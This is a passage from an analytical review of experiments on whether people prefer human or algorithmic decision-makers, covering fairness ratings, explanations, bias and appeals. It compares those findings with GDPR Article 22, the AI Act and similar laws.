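When price and speed were equal and people knew neither error rate, 65% chose the human. When told that both rarely made mistakes, 60% still did, and a difference in accuracy can't explain that preference. The reason could be moral aversion, or people may have expected a human to listen to them.

When the error rates were unknown but the algorithm was faster or cheaper, 65% of people chose the algorithm over a human. The benefit could be considerable, such as a traffic fine of $200 from the algorithm instead of $300 from the judge. People may take a $100 saving and still think the state should use a judge, and the survey didn't ask whether using the algorithm would be wrong.

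Among people the survey had first assigned to an error-prone human, 28% kept the human even though the algorithm rarely made mistakes. They may not all have had a moral objection to algorithms. When the error rates were reversed, 17% chose the error-prone algorithm even though it was no cheaper, and presumably not all of them had a moral objection to humans. Inattention and inertia probably account for a good part of both groups.

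In 2018, the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Bambauer and Risch left out the most serious decisions, such as criminal sentencing, so their results don't refute this. But the results do suggest that the aversion doesn't extend to everything Article 22 covers.

People's choices also depended on which option they were randomly assigned first. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those who started with an algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those who started with a human switched to an algorithm. A law that makes human decisions the default, or one that makes automated decisions the default and lets people opt out, may therefore create some of the support that later surveys find for its default.

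People's judgments were the same whether the decision-maker could see only public data or also private information, such as a credit report. EU and UK law limit automated decisions more strictly when they use sensitive data. This experiment doesn't support that distinction, but it is a weak test of it, because a credit report isn't sensitive data in the legal sense and people might feel differently about their medical history.

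### Reasons written for one person

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether an explanation makes automated decisions more acceptable. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. They read letters from public authorities to an asylum seeker who wanted to move near his sister, a mother who needed a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree.

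Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in how they explained the decision. In the daycare case, one version refused the place without explanation, one added that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and one described the general criteria. Two other versions gave reasons specific to the mother's case, either that the daycare centres she had named had no free places or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

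Participants rated the human decision fairer by more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when no individual reasons were given. The gap shrank to 0.17 or 0.21 points when individual reasons were given, depending on the kind of reason. It almost disappeared for the university application and remained clearest for daycare, at 0.26 or 0.36 points.

The researchers estimate that an automated letter explaining the cause of the refusal scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's letter that gave no reasons. This suggests that many people would regard a program that explains its decision as fairer than a clerk who won't. That is hard to reconcile with a strong moral aversion to automated decisions, at least for daycare places and university admissions.

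In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, and the findings support this. Participants rated this kind of explanation about as highly as a direct statement of the cause. They preferred the direct statement only in the daycare case, perhaps because the mother's letter sounded as if she should have asked for less.

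But people also valued explanations from human officials. An individual explanation raised the rating of a human decision by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for an automated one. The AI Act's right to an explanation fits this attitude better than the GDPR's, because it also covers decisions that a person took part in.

However, perceived fairness is not a reliable measure of how good an explanation is. The sentence about "applicable regulations" gave the mother no information, yet sentences like it raised ratings by 0.3 points or more. An authority could easily improve its survey results by adding such sentences, without explaining its decisions any better.

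### Choosing an impartial judge

Recital 71 mentions discrimination as a danger of automated decisions, but humans can discriminate too. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) examined whether people would choose a machine because it is impartial. Their 212 participants, almost all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting exercise and a puzzle. The experimenters then paired them and let them choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings.

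Neither decision-maker had anything to gain. To make bias possible, the researchers first asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred and, in some sessions, revealed the answers. In earlier research, grouping people by something this trivial led them to favour their own group.

Participants chose the algorithm over the human 63.3% of the time when nobody knew the others' paintings and 63.9% of the time when they did, so the possibility of bias had no effect. It also made no difference whether a participant could expect the human to favour her or her partner. People preferred the algorithm for a moral decision, one about fairness, but not because they feared the human would be prejudiced.

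Participants may have chosen the algorithm partly because of its design. The researchers had asked 506 people how they would divide the tokens, and the algorithm used their answers as probabilities. If 76% of them would have left one person's earnings from the counting exercise untouched, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Participants knew that it relied on several hundred people's views of fairness, and they may have preferred the judgment of many people to that of one. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that they wanted a machine to settle a moral question.

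They were also slightly happier with the human's decisions, whatever those were. Something similar happened by accident in Bambauer and Risch's survey. Their software denied payment to people who had failed an attention check, and more than twenty of them asked the researchers to override it. They had little to lose by asking, and the researchers were the obvious people to contact. Still, someone may be content to let a machine decide and want a person only once it has decided against her, and the GDPR's right to human intervention fits this attitude well.

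### When the decision is wrong

An experiment by the American research organisation RAND found the strongest reaction against machines. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) told 5,000 Americans about a well-qualified applicant who didn't get a job, and about an unemployed person who lost benefits because of a false suspicion of fraud. An AI made the decision in some versions and people did in others.

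In the job story, 65.3% of participants called the AI's process unfair, but only 23.4% called the human's unfair. In the benefits story the figures were 70% and 41.5%, although the same eligible person lost the same money through the same mistake in both versions. Most participants apparently excused an official's error that they considered unfair when a machine made it.

This may partly be a double standard, but much of the reaction may be about accuracy, since 72% thought the AI's process could lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% for the officials' process. It could also be reasonable to take a program's mistake more seriously, because the program may repeat it in every similar case. Treyger and colleagues mention a system in Michigan that produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, a number that a single careless clerk could hardly have reached.

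Concern about bias played a much smaller part. In the job story, 55.3% of participants thought the AI might be biased against certain groups, and 52.5% thought the same of the human recruiters. In the benefits story, the difference between AI and human decision-makers was not statistically significant. When participants compared the two directly, a slight majority thought AI makes less biased decisions. The discrimination that Recital 71 warns about doesn't seem to be the main reason these participants objected to the AI.

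They were also slightly more willing to take legal action against the AI's decision than against the human's. In the British permit experiment, people judged a system fairer and more acceptable when an appeal was possible. The right to contest therefore has good support, though these results don't show that a human must hear the appeal.

### Do people get used to it?

Lawmakers might expect objections to automated decisions to fade if people object mainly because such decisions are unfamiliar. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested this on Mechanical Turk. American workers applied for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. Some heard that an algorithm had chosen who would get it, and others that a staff member had. The choice was actually random, and everyone did the same work.

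Several days after being assigned tasks, about 1,500 workers answered a seemingly unconnected survey about using algorithms instead of officials to decide on parole, visas, food stamps and other public matters. Their views didn't depend on whether an algorithm or a person had assigned their work, or on whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid task.

People who had worked under the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job, so they had noticed its role. But they didn't draw a conclusion about government from the experience.

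Reading about AI did change opinions. Some workers classified experts' comments on the benefits or risks of AI as part of their task. Those who read mainly about benefits became 12 percentage points more likely to support using an algorithm to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read mainly about risks became 8 points less likely. Even people who had been sceptical became more favourable after reading about the benefits.

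Support for using AI in parole decisions, by contrast, was low from the start, as it was for other decisions that punish individuals, and the comments hardly affected it. This resistance is closer to what we would expect of a moral conviction, though general praise of AI gives people little reason to trust it with parole. Only 15% of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so people who now use such systems every day might react differently.

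### Why the experiments disagree

In experiments where people chose between a human and an algorithm, about half or more chose the algorithm. When they rated one procedure without seeing the alternative, they usually rated the human higher. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for themselves and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers didn't seem to differ. This seems to weigh against one explanation for the gap between choices and ratings, which is that people follow their own interests when a decision concerns them and their principles when they judge a public policy.

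The choice itself seems more likely to make the difference, because people who have to choose weigh what they would gain or lose. Bambauer and Risch's data could be used to support either preference, because most people chose a human, but most chose the algorithm once it was faster or cheaper. This doesn't explain the result with the tokens, where the algorithm was neither faster nor cheaper, but there it drew on several hundred people's judgments.

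People's judgments also depend on what they know about accuracy. Treyger and colleagues described a bad result without giving error rates, so participants had to guess how common such mistakes were, and they guessed that the AI made more of them. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, when one option had a low error rate and the other a high one, at least 74% of people chose the more accurate option, whether it was the human or the algorithm.

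The participants differed too. Students and Mechanical Turk workers may be more comfortable with algorithms than other people. But this can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also used Mechanical Turk and found that fully automated decisions scored lowest.

The table compares the lines the law draws with these results. A match doesn't show that lawmakers acted on the public's view, since lawmakers and the public may have had the same worries for different reasons.

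| Legal line | What the experiments found | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated or assisted (Article 22) | Fairness ratings fell when human analysis became occasional and fell again when it disappeared, but occasional analysis scored about as well as an official alone | Partly |
| Serious effects or minor ones (Article 22) | Most people chose a human for a traffic fine, but most chose the algorithm for a bank loan | Partly; the law's own example doesn't fit |
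| Full automation only without discretion (Germany, South Korea) | For parking permits, people in the UK wanted less human input where officials had more discretion, while public employees preferred humans for complex tasks | Unclear |
| Stricter rules for sensitive data (EU, UK) | Access to private information made no difference | No, but the test was weak |
| Duty to explain (GDPR, AI Act) | Individual reasons closed more than half of the gap between human and automated decisions | Yes, though people also valued reasons from officials |
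| Right to contest (GDPR, UK, California) | The chance to appeal made systems more acceptable, and people were willing to challenge an AI in court | Yes, but not necessarily before a human |
| Human intervention after the decision (GDPR, UK) | People who had chosen an algorithm were slightly happier with human decisions afterwards | Probably |
| Discrimination as a reason for the rule (Recital 71) | People suspected humans and AI of bias to a similar degree, and possible human bias didn't affect whom they chose | Mostly no |
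| Less human review as a system proves itself (staged pilots) | Working under an algorithm didn't make people more willing to let algorithms make public decisions | No |
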